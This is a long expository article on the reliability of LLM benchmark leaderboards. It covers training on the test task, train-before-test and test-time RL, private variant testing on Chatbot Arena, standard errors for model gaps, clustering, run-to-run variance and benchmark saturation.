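Researchers agree that test answers don't belong in training data, and some benchmark makers keep their questions private for this reason. It is less clear whether models should practice the kind of task a test uses. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) treats such practice as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. For example, some developers add instructions and sample answers to the text a model first learns from. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mix of training data partly by checking which mixes produced models that did well on benchmarks.

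To measure the effect, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, meaning models without the later training that turns them into chatbots. They used MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and compared models trained before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report such practices. Models trained with more computing power usually score higher, so the researchers adjusted for that:

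$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is the computing power used in pretraining, $c_e$ is the point below which models only guess, and $r$ is the accuracy of guessing. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the accuracy gap between newer and older models that used equal computing power. The newer models led by 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

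The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, giving each a short extra round of training. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice examples from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the gap nearly disappeared.

Memorized answers probably don't explain the original gap. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the harness usually measures how likely the model finds each answer without showing it the list of options. Newer and older models did about equally well this way. When the researchers listed the options, as MMLU does, the newer models took a large lead on the same questions:

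| Test with the options listed | Gap before equal training | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| ARC-Challenge | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

The newer models seem to have been better at multiple-choice questions without necessarily knowing more. If they had simply memorized the answers, they should have led in both formats. The reverse experiment on MMLU also fits this explanation, because the newer models' lead became statistically insignificant when the harness didn't list the options.

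Uneven preparation can make one family of models look far better than another. On MMLU, every Pythia model scored about as well as guessing, while Qwen 1.5 models beat both Pythia and Llama 2 models that used similar computing power. Qwen's developers had included instruction data in pretraining, and Pythia's training data probably contained little of it. After equal fine-tuning, none of the three families clearly outperformed the others at similar computing power.

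Newer models can still be better than older ones, since many were trained with more compute, which the comparison controls for. Llama 3 8B also matched Llama 2 70B after similar pretraining compute, and the smaller model is much cheaper to run.

### Training every model before the test

If uneven practice makes leaderboards disagree, the leaderboards should agree more when every model gets the same practice. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a method they call train-before-test. They compared 61 models from six families on 24 benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice.

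The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of each model for each benchmark, using that benchmark's training questions, which don't appear in the test. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. Each copy went through its training data five times at each of three learning rates, which set how much the model changes at each step. They kept the version that did best on separate validation questions, then ran it on the test.

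Average tau between benchmarks rose from 0.52 before the training to 0.76 after it, and it rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The 61 models form 1,830 pairs, so two benchmarks ranked an average of about 440 pairs of models in opposite orders before the training and about 220 after it.

The improvement was largest for benchmarks that had disagreed most with the rest. The average tau between NQ-Open, which asks models to write short factual answers, and the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. Agreement also improved between tests of the same subject, with tau between the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, rising from 0.55 to 0.84.

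Sampling error explains little of this. When Zhang and colleagues counted statistically insignificant differences between models as ties, practice still raised tau from 0.58 to 0.77. Putting five worked examples in the prompt, a weaker form of practice, raised tau from its original 0.52 to only 0.61.

### Perplexity and a common factor

One worry is that fine-tuning creates the agreement by making the models more alike. To check, Zhang and colleagues looked at perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. They measured it in bits per byte:

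$$\text{bits per byte} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{t} \log_2 p_t$$

Here $B$ is the length of the text in bytes and $p_t$ is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower is better. The text came from Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and arXiv pages from 2025, after all the models were released, so none could have memorized it.

The average tau between perplexity rankings and benchmark rankings was 0.48 without fine-tuning and 0.74 with fine-tuning for both. For base models, the average tau between perplexity rankings before any fine-tuning and benchmark rankings afterwards was 0.78, so fine-tuning seems to have revealed an order that already existed. For models that had already received chatbot training, tau was only 0.51, probably because that training improves benchmark scores while making a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

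The researchers also used principal component analysis to find the single number per model that best accounts for the whole table of scores. This number explained 70% of the variation before equal training and 86% after. Among Qwen models alone, the share rose from 74% to 93%. The number tended to be higher for models pretrained with more computing power.

These results suggest that much of the apparent specialization among the models came from uneven practice. But the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and so wide a range raises tau. Agreement was much lower among models of similar size:

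| Parameters | Tau without equal training | Tau with equal training |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 billion | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 billion | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 billion | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 billion | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 billion | 0.15 | 0.43 |

Equal training increased agreement between benchmarks in every group, but at a tau of 0.28, two benchmarks still rank 36% of model pairs in opposite orders. The 7-to-8-billion group is a better guide to the top of a leaderboard than the full set of 61, because the leading models are also close together. The remaining disagreement could come from chance, incomplete fine-tuning or real differences between the models.

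### Limits of equal training

Train-before-test requires either a model's weights or a service that lets outsiders fine-tune it. Most of today's leading models are closed, and some companies don't make fine-tuning easy. The experiment provides little direct evidence about those models, which are also far more capable than any that Zhang and colleagues tested. The method needs training questions too, and many benchmarks don't come with them.

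The choice of benchmarks may have helped the method a little. Zhang and colleagues left out five benchmarks because more than a fifth of the models, mostly very small ones, didn't improve on them with fine-tuning.

Unlike an ordinary leaderboard, the method also estimates a model's potential, meaning how well it could do after training for a task. A hospital that plans to fine-tune a model on its own records should care about that potential. Someone who uses a chatbot as it comes benefits from whatever practice its developer gave it, so the practice is part of the product. The practice becomes misleading when a leaderboard presents skill at multiple-choice questions as knowledge of law or medicine.

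### Practice without training data

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) proposes a version that needs only one question with a known answer. This version uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

The model first trains on the single question, which teaches it the format. It then answers each of the benchmark's questions 32 times, and training rewards the answer it gives most often, without using the correct answers. In a check on 500 mathematics problems, models did about as well on the half they hadn't trained on, so they weren't just adapting to particular questions.

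The rank correlation between GSM8K and MathQA rose from 0.58 to 0.91. In a test with one small model, the method took 6.6 times as long as ordinary testing, compared with 32 times for fine-tuning on a large training set. It also avoids the choice of training set, which changed one model's score on the 500 problems by more than 16 points.

The first step matters when the task is unfamiliar. On a test of medical diagnosis, a small Qwen model that skipped it learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time, because a model that always gives the same answer is perfectly consistent. With both steps, Google's Gemma-3-1B improved from 21.9% to 42.3% on the same test.

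Wang and Heckel also used the method to compare base models with versions that other researchers had trained to reason better. Those versions had beaten the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B by an average of 27 points in published results. After every model had the same practice, the lead almost vanished, though models trained on the outputs of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 stayed ahead.

Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning came from familiarity with the task. But several of the improved versions had gone through reinforcement learning on mathematics, so the practice may have given the base model much the same training. If so, the improvement is easy to reproduce but may still be real. The published scores also came from different test settings, which could account for some of the original gap.

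The method still needs access to the weights. Majority voting also works badly for programming, where many different programs can be correct, and the researchers haven't tried it on agent tasks.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Arena's visitors keep writing new prompts, so its questions are harder to leak than a fixed list. Developers can still prepare for it by testing unreleased models there. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), the best-known criticism of the site, examined data on 2 million battles and 243 models. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the site.

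"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that between January and March 2025, Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, all shortly before the release of Llama 4, and Google tested 10. Meta's total rises to 43 when Arena's separate leaderboard for image tasks is included. The paper found no private variants from academic labs. A developer could compare its variants' scores and publish only the best one.

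Publishing the best of many scores favours lucky variants as well as good ones. To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

They also argued that the site gave large companies more data. OpenAI's models received about 20.4% of the data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. On some days a single OpenAI or Google model appeared in up to 34% of battles, compared with at most 3.3% for the small company Reka.

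Such data could be useful because people often ask the same things. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a model with different shares of Arena data and compared their answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the site:

| Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
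|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The same training more than doubled the win rate on one test but did not improve results on the other. This is good evidence that preparation can make leaderboards disagree, but weaker evidence that the model learned tricks specific to Arena. Practice at open-ended conversation could make a chatbot better in general without helping it answer multiple-choice questions.

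The last complaint was about Arena's removal of models. Arena officially listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found 205 that had almost stopped appearing in battles. This affected 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of open ones.

Removing a model can distort the ratings when the mix of prompts changes. In one of their simulations, model B beats model D 90% of the time on one kind of prompt and 20% of the time on another. With equal numbers of both and no ties, B would win 55% of their battles, which implies a Bradley-Terry rating gap of 0.2. If D leaves before the second kind of prompt becomes common, B's win rate against D stays near 90%, which implies a gap of 2.2. Removing D also changed the order of the remaining models in the simulation.

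### Arena's reply and its later rules

LMArena rejected much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that any developer could test private variants and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It argued that larger companies tested more models because they made more. It had also helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025.

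Some of the dispute was about definitions. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and gave 40.9% instead. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding the open-weight models in Singh and colleagues' data brings the total to about 39%, close to LMArena's figure.

The two sides disagreed much more about how much private testing raises a score. Singh and colleagues report inconsistent results from their simulation, with a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in the summary but about 50 points from 20 in the main text. LMArena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expected it to shrink to zero as new votes came in.

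Much of this gap arises because the two sides simulated different things. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the operators, describes a simulation of identical submissions, where any gain could come only from luck. Singh and colleagues simulated variants that differed in quality, so the gain depends on how much they differ. The operators fairly object that this amount was arbitrary. But real variants do differ in quality, so simulating identical ones probably understates how much a developer can gain.

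LMArena also replied that the scores of the two identical Cohere models were within each other's margins of error. That is true, but a developer allowed to publish only the higher score would still have gained four places by luck.

The operators' best argument was that finding the better variant helps users, because they then get a better model. This holds only if the developer releases the variant it tested. In April 2025, the version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on the leaderboard was an experimental one that differed from the public release. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta had customized this version to appeal to human voters and should have made that clearer.

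Arena has since changed several rules. According to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, the site began publishing a list of retired models in June 2025 and promised to share all the votes behind its public leaderboard from July. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) required developers who wanted a score listed before a model's public release to confirm in writing that the tested version was identical to the one they would release. Arena removes the model if the two differ.

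The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules. If a model collected votes before its release, its score stays "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. The policy also says that Arena reweights votes so that showing some models more often doesn't bias the scores. But reweighting can't show how a retired model would have done on newer prompts.

Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including a limit of perhaps three private variants at a time and permanent publication of every score. Arena still lets developers test as many variants as its system can handle and withdraw them without publishing the results. New votes will correct a score that was high by luck, but a developer can still choose the variant that Arena's voters like best, even if another would do better on other leaderboards.

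## Sampling error and the gap between two models

Two identical Cohere models scored 17 points apart on Chatbot Arena. Benchmarks can also show a gap between models that are equally good. Whether a small lead is evidence of a real difference depends mainly on how many items the test has and how often the two models get the same ones right.

### The standard error of a score

Suppose a model has a probability $p$ of getting a randomly chosen item right. Its mark on that item is 1 or 0, with a variance of $p(1-p)$. Averaging over $n$ independent items divides the variance by $n$, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

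$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A model that scores 91% on 500 items has a standard error of 1.28 points. Scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy about 95% of the time, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 88.5% to 93.5%. Halving the standard error requires four times as many items.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) urged researchers to print this number next to every score. At the time, Chatbot Arena published margins of error, but question-and-answer benchmarks rarely did.

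The formula can fail badly on small tests. If a model gets 20 out of 20 items right, its estimated standard error is zero, as if it could never make a mistake. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of various sizes and found that "95%" intervals from 100 items contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval:

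$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed score and $z$ is 1.96. For 20 out of 20, both methods give a lower limit of about 84%. The error at 100 items is fairly small by comparison, and the simulation included models with true accuracies close to 0% or 100%, where the simple formula is least accurate.

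### The standard error of a gap

Now suppose model A scores 91% and model B scores 90% on 500 items. If the two scores were independent, their variances would add:

$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2} = \sqrt{1.28^2 + 1.34^2} \approx 1.85 \text{ points}$$

A's lead of one point is then only about half a standard error.

But the models answered the same items, and a hard item tends to be hard for both. A paired comparison uses this by looking at the difference on each item, which is 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 otherwise. If exactly one model is right on a share $d$ of the items and the gap is $g$, then

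$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{d - g^2}{n}}$$

If only A is right on 3.5% of items and only B is right on 2.5%, then $d$ is 6% and the standard error falls to about 1.1 points. If the models' mistakes were unrelated, exactly one model would be right on 17.2% of items, and the paired formula would give 1.85 points again.

Pairing helps most when two models tend to get the same questions right and wrong. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared neighbouring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro. Second place led third by 1.73 points, and fifth led sixth by 1.88. Although these gaps are almost the same size, reliably detecting the first takes 778 questions and the second about 5,800, because the correlation between the two models' marks was 0.93 in the first pair and 0.45 in the second.

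A paired comparison needs each model's result on every question, but many leaderboards publish only total scores. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the paired error for more than 100,000 pairs of models. Wang's rule of thumb is that, on many benchmarks, the standard error of the gap between two similar models is about the same as that of one model's score.

On HLE-Diamond, Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by four points. Treating the scores as independent gives a standard error of about 2.1 points for the gap, so the lead is about 1.9 standard errors, which is borderline significant. Wang's rule gives a standard error of about 1.5 points, which would make the lead 2.7 standard errors and hard to explain by chance. Only the item-level results could show which estimate of the standard error is more accurate.

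### Overlapping intervals

People often call two models tied if their confidence intervals overlap, but this rule requires too large a gap. In the 500-item example, the intervals stop overlapping when the gap reaches about 5.1 points. A gap of about 3.6 points is enough in a test that treats the scores as independent, and about 2.1 is enough in a paired test. If A led by 3 points and 6% of items still separated the models, the intervals would overlap, but the lead would be 2.8 paired standard errors.

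The overlap check adds the two margins together, as if both scores were likely to be off by the full amount in opposite directions. Arena's rank spread uses this check, so it tends to leave models tied when a direct comparison could separate them.

Checking whether B's score lies outside A's confidence interval is too lenient, because it ignores the error in B's score. If the two scores are independent and have similar margins of error, the gap has to be about 1.4 times A's margin to be statistically significant. Wang points out that Meta's report on Llama 3 gave margins of around 7 points on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 items. By this unpaired method, a gap would have to be about 10 points to be significant, and many gaps in the report were smaller.

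### How many items a lead needs

The test would need about 6,600 items for a one-point gap to reach 1.96 standard errors if the two models' scores were independent, or about 2,300 if the scores were paired item by item.

Even that isn't enough to detect the gap reliably. If the true lead is exactly 1.96 standard errors, chance will push the observed lead below the threshold about half the time. To clear it 80% of the time, the true lead has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher, or 2.80 in total. Statisticians call this 80% power. The number of items required is

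$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(d - g^2)}{g^2}$$

which comes to about 4,700 with pairing. Without pairing it is about 13,500.

Miller did a similar calculation for a three-point gap, using made-up but plausible inputs, and found that detecting it would take 969 items. Many agent benchmarks are far smaller. Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, has 66 tasks. If two models get different results on 20% of the tasks in a test that size, the true gap between them would have to be about 15 points for the test to detect it reliably.

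Large tests can also fail to separate models with similar scores. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 items, but Kotawala found that four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in its top ten were smaller than 2.80 standard errors. The sixth and seventh models were only 0.08 points apart.

Results just above and just below the 1.96 threshold provide similar evidence. On HellaSwag, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B were 0.46 points apart on 10,042 items. One version of the paired test gave a p-value of 0.049 and another gave 0.054, so whether the gap was significant depended on the version used. Kotawala calculates that detecting a gap of that size with 80% power would take about twice as many items.

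These formulas also assume that the number of items was fixed before anyone saw results. Adding items until the lead looks convincing makes a false lead more likely, because each new check could produce one by chance. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally good models and checked the ranking 200 times as results came in. Methods with a nominal 5% error rate produced at least one false claim in 30% to 51% of runs. Picking the best of many models creates a related problem, because luck partly determines which one comes first.

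### How often equally good tests disagree

The formula for how often two tests disagree, $2p(1-p)$, needs a value for $p$, the probability that each one puts the better model first. The standard error supplies it. If chance errors follow a normal distribution,

$$p = \Phi\left(\frac{g}{\text{SE}}\right)$$

where $g$ is now the true gap and $\Phi$ is the share of a normal distribution below a given value. In the paired example, the gap is 0.91 standard errors, so $p$ is about 0.82. Two separate 500-item tests would therefore rank A and B in opposite orders about 30% of the time, even with the same prompts, scoring rule and skill.

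| True gap in standard errors | Chance that one test is right | Chance that two tests disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 43% |
| 1 | 84% | 27% |
| 1.96 | 97.5% | 5% |
| 2.80 | 99.7% | 0.5% |

If every pair of models on a leaderboard were as close as A and B, the expected tau between the two tests would be only 0.41.

Many neighbours on real leaderboards are even closer. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, examined 394 leads between models at adjacent ranks on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Only three passed an ordinary significance test, and the median lead was 0.17 standard errors. For a true gap of that size, two new tests would disagree about which model was better 49% of the time. With 395 models on the leaderboard, most neighbours were bound to be close, and models far apart may still have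 been distinguishable.

That leaderboard averaged six benchmarks with equal weights, which makes the smaller ones a large source of error. Yang and Chen give an example with five related models and two benchmarks, GSM8K with 1,319 items and MMLU with 14,042. GSM8K accounted for about 91% of the sampling variance in the combined score, so adding more MMLU items would have reduced that variance only slightly.

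How well a benchmark separates models depends on the gaps between their scores as well as the noise. *Signal and Noise* measured both in models trained on 25 different datasets. It defined a benchmark's signal as the largest gap between any two models' scores, and its noise as how much one model's score varied near the end of training, with both divided by the average score. It then checked whether small models ranked the datasets in the same order as larger ones. Across benchmarks, the ratio of signal to noise predicted how well the rankings agreed, with a correlation of 0.79, while neither signal nor noise predicted it well alone. But the noise came from repeated tests on the same items, so the ratio leaves out the error from having chosen those items.

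### Related items

The formulas so far assume that items are independent, but benchmarks often contain groups of related items, such as several questions about one passage. One misreading of the passage may make all of a model's answers wrong, so ten such questions provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

If items come in groups of $m$ and the correlation between results within a group is $\rho$, the variance of the score grows by a factor called the design effect:

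$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how reusing templates affects sampling error on GSM-Symbolic, which makes many variants of each school mathematics problem from a template. A small model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates. Results on problems from the same template had a correlation of about 0.74, which gives a design effect of 7.7, so the 100 problems from ten templates were as informative as about 13 independent ones.

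Coding tasks from the same software project are much less alike. All 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 projects, and the correlation within a project was typically 0.03 to 0.04. Even so, Qiu found that 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 chosen at random from the whole benchmark.

Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which adds up the deviations within each group $c$ before squaring them:

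$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_{i \in c}(s_i - \bar s)\Big)^2}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score on item $i$ and $\bar s$ is the average. If a model does unusually well or badly on a whole group, its deviations add up instead of cancelling out. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was about three times the ordinary one.

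Clustering can also change whether a gap is statistically significant. In one of Miller's examples, two fictional models score 78.0% and 75.3% on MGSM, which has 2,500 questions but only 250 different problems, each translated into several languages. Treating all the questions and both scores as independent puts the lead at about 2.3 standard errors, but accounting for clustering and pairing reduces it to 1.6.

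The clustered formula needs a reasonable number of groups. When Qiu tried a similar method on SWE-bench Verified with tasks from only two projects, the 95% intervals contained the full-benchmark score 53% of the time. Estimating the correlation from other models' published results instead raised that to between 94% and 95%.

Sometimes it's unclear what should count as a group. When Kotawala grouped MMLU-Pro's items by its 14 subjects, the number of pairs of neighbouring models that fell short of 80% power rose from four of nine to six. Fourth place led fifth by 6.6 points. Detecting that gap would take 432 items if they were independent, but 13,621 with clustering, because most of the lead came from particular subjects.

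That calculation treats the subjects as a sample, which makes sense for someone who wants to know whether the lead would hold on other subjects, but is too strict for someone who cares about these 14 in their current proportions. In Qiu's results on MATH-500, the standard deviation was 2.9 times as large when the mix of subjects and difficulty levels varied between samples as when it stayed the same. With a fixed mix, ordinary intervals needed no correction.

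### Variation between runs

A model can also give different answers to the same item. The variance of its score therefore has two parts:

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{items}} + \frac{V_{\text{runs}}}{K}\right)$$

$V_{\text{items}}$ is how much the model's chance of success varies from item to item, $V_{\text{runs}}$ is how much its result varies between attempts at the same item, and $K$ is the number of attempts per item. More attempts reduce only the part of the error that comes from $V_{\text{runs}}$. In an example of Miller's with 198 items, going from one attempt to ten still cuts the smallest gap detectable with 80% power from 13.2 points to about 7.5.

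Wang found that when two models' answers are paired by item, variation between runs usually contributes more error than the choice of items. Pairing cancels much of the error from the choice of items because the same items are hard for similar models. It doesn't cancel the random variation between runs, which is independent for each model. On HumanEval, pairing alone reduced the gap needed for significance from 11 points to 8, and pairing with repeated attempts reduced it to between 2 and 4.

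On *WatchPoint* (2026), a web-development benchmark, 113 of 980 tasks switched between pass and fail when the same model ran twice at temperature zero. Most of those switches should cancel out, and if they were independent, the overall score would typically change by only about one percentage point. Scores on small subsets are less stable, and the pass rate on one project fell from 30% to 0%.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran each of 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature ten times on SWE-bench Verified. Depending on the combination, the best and worst scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. The range of ten runs is usually about three standard deviations, so a typical run differs from the average by much less than that, but a two-point improvement from a single run is still unconvincing. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results*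 (2026), which summarizes their power analysis, detecting a two-point gain takes about nine runs and a one-point gain about 36.

A ranking can change from run to run even when the items stay the same. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents speed up software, ran eight agents three times. Between any two rounds, two or three of the 28 pairs of agents changed order (Kendall's tau of 0.79 to 0.86). The first, second and last places stayed the same, and only agents with similar scores swapped.

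A score that is stable across runs can still be imprecise. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), an agent tried each of 50 computer tasks five times. It got full credit every time on 42 tasks and never got it on six, so its score of about 87% barely changed between runs. But with only 50 tasks, the standard error from the choice of tasks is still almost 5 percentage points.

Lowering the temperature to make scores more stable can have a similar effect. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions. At temperature zero, it always gets half the questions right and the other half wrong. Miller shows that this removes the variation between runs but triples the variance from the choice of questions, which extra attempts cannot reduce.

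### The objection that a benchmark is not a sample

Some people argue that a fixed benchmark has no sampling error because every model answers every item. On this view, if model A gets 455 of 500 items right and model B gets 450, A is better on this benchmark.

Survey statistics has a formula that supports this. If someone draws $n$ items at random from a fixed set of $N$, the standard error shrinks by a factor of

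$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{n}{N}}$$

which is zero when the test includes every item. Khosravi and Huo's method works with either view, so a model's ability can mean its average on the fixed benchmark or its expected score on new items from the same source. Kotawala likewise says that no test of the gap is needed if only these exact items matter.

Sometimes only the exact items matter. Wang's examples are a driving test with published questions and important open problems, where a single solution is impressive. Even then, scores vary between runs, so A's 455 and B's 450 could swap on a second attempt.

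However, most people who consult a leaderboard want to know how models will do on other tasks. The objection also explains away much of the disagreement between leaderboards. If each result applies only to its own items, model A can win on one set and model B on another without contradiction. The results conflict only if both are supposed to measure a skill that goes beyond the items, and in that case the items are a sample.

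Benchmark questions are rarely a random sample of the prompts they are meant to represent. Ailem and colleagues note that the full range of those prompts is usually undefined, and that different applications would need a different range. The standard error estimates how much a score would vary if the benchmark used other questions of the same kind. It doesn't account for the difference between the benchmark's questions and those a particular user will ask, and adding more questions of the same kind won't reduce that difference.

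## Saturated benchmarks

A standard error of one point hardly matters when two models are 20 points apart. But as models improve, their scores on a benchmark cluster near the maximum, and the gaps between them can become smaller than the standard error. The benchmark is then saturated, and its ranking of the leading models is unreliable.

### How scores bunch up

Suppose model B makes half as many mistakes as model A. On a hard test with 1,000 items, A might score 60% and B 80%. On an easy test of the same length, A might score 98% and B 99%, so B's lead shrinks from 20 points to one. The standard error of the gap also shrinks when scores are near 100%, but by less than the lead does. If the scores are independent, it falls from 2.0 points to 0.54, which puts B 10 standard errors ahead on the hard test and only 1.8 ahead on the easy one.

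A saturated benchmark can hide large differences between models. Agarwal and Jain list a score of 98.6% on MATH-500 for Sarvam-105B, an Indian model, so no other model could beat it there by more than 1.4 points. On Humanity's Last Exam with tools, Sarvam-105B scored 11.2% and Claude Opus 5 scored 64.7%.

### Ceilings below 100%

The real ceiling is often lower than 100% because the answer key contains mistakes. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the items have a wrong answer in the key, then

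$$\text{score} = (1-\varepsilon)\,a + \varepsilon\, m$$

where $a$ is the model's accuracy on the sound items and $m$ is how often it gives the key's wrong answer on the faulty ones. If 5% of the items are faulty, a model that always gives the true answer scores 95%. A model that scores 97% must have matched the wrong key on at least 40% of the faulty items, perhaps because it memorized the key or made the same mistake as the person who wrote it.

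Faulty items matter most when the leaders are close. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 50 of 1,000 items, and model A gets 940 of the other 950 right while model B gets 931. If neither model ever gives the key's wrong answer, A leads by nine items. If B gives it on ten items and A on none, B leads by one because ten of its wrong answers were marked correct.

Software tests can have the same problem. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified after finding that its tests rejected correct solutions to many of the tasks that models often failed. Artificial Analysis found that its 60-second time limit on SciCode, a scientific coding benchmark, had failed some programs that were correct but slow, so it raised the limit to 300 seconds and regraded the answers.

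Even a perfect key can't give a ceiling of 100% if a question has several good answers and the key accepts only one. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a "reliability ceiling" for any task:

$$R^* = \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)}$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the desired output before anyone sees the prompt, and $I(X;Y)$ is how much of that uncertainty the prompt removes. If there are eight equally likely outputs, the uncertainty is 3 bits. A prompt that narrows them down to two leaves 1 bit, so $R^*$ is 2/3. The model still has to guess between two outputs, so its best possible accuracy is 50%, which shows that $R^*$ isn't the highest score a model could get.

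Giving the model more context, such as which codebase a question is about, can close some of the gap between $R^*$ and 1. The rest of the gap comes from differences in taste and will remain. Majumdar found that top scores on mathematics benchmarks were near perfect when the benchmarks saturated, while the leading models on most writing benchmarks clustered well below the maximum. This fits the theory, but it could also mean that today's models share the same weaknesses.

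### Akhtar and colleagues' definition and index

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated if its top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest score that seems achievable. If the scores are that close but not near the maximum, the benchmark has stagnated, and better models' scores may spread out again. The definition doesn't include human performance, since models can all beat people and still differ from each other.

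To measure saturation, the researchers compare the first and fifth scores on a leaderboard, $s_1$ and $s_5$:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{n^{0.5}}}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

This is the gap divided by its standard error, except that the formula uses the square root of the item count $n$ instead of $n$. The saturation index $S$ is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the error. Akhtar and colleagues label values below 0.01 very low, 0.01 to 0.3 low, 0.3 to 0.7 moderate, 0.7 to 0.9 high, and 0.9 or above very high.

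Suppose the first model scores 92% and the fifth 89% on 10,000 items. The square root of 10,000 is 100, so

$$R = \frac{0.03}{\sqrt{(0.0736 + 0.0979)/100}} \approx 0.72, \qquad S \approx 0.59$$

That counts as moderate saturation. With the full item count, the gap is 7.2 standard errors and $S$ is nearly zero. The two models are clearly different, but taking the square root of the item count makes the standard error ten times as large, which hides the difference.

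The researchers use the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and they didn't want a few huge ones to dominate. But a huge test really can detect smaller differences. The effect is easy to see in the five benchmarks they describe in detail. The last two columns here use the full item count and treat the scores as independent:

| Benchmark | Items | Gap, first to fifth | Published index | Gap in ordinary standard errors | Index with full item count |
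|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | 2.9 | under 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | 4.2 | under 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | 8.7 | under 0.001 |

LiveCodeBench gets a "high" label even though its first and fifth models are 2.9 standard errors apart.

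The labels also conflict with the paper's own test for telling models apart. Akhtar and colleagues treat models as indistinguishable if the gap is at most 1.96 standard errors. At exactly 1.96, $S$ is about 0.02, which they label low saturation. A benchmark can therefore fail to separate its top five models and still be labeled as having low saturation.

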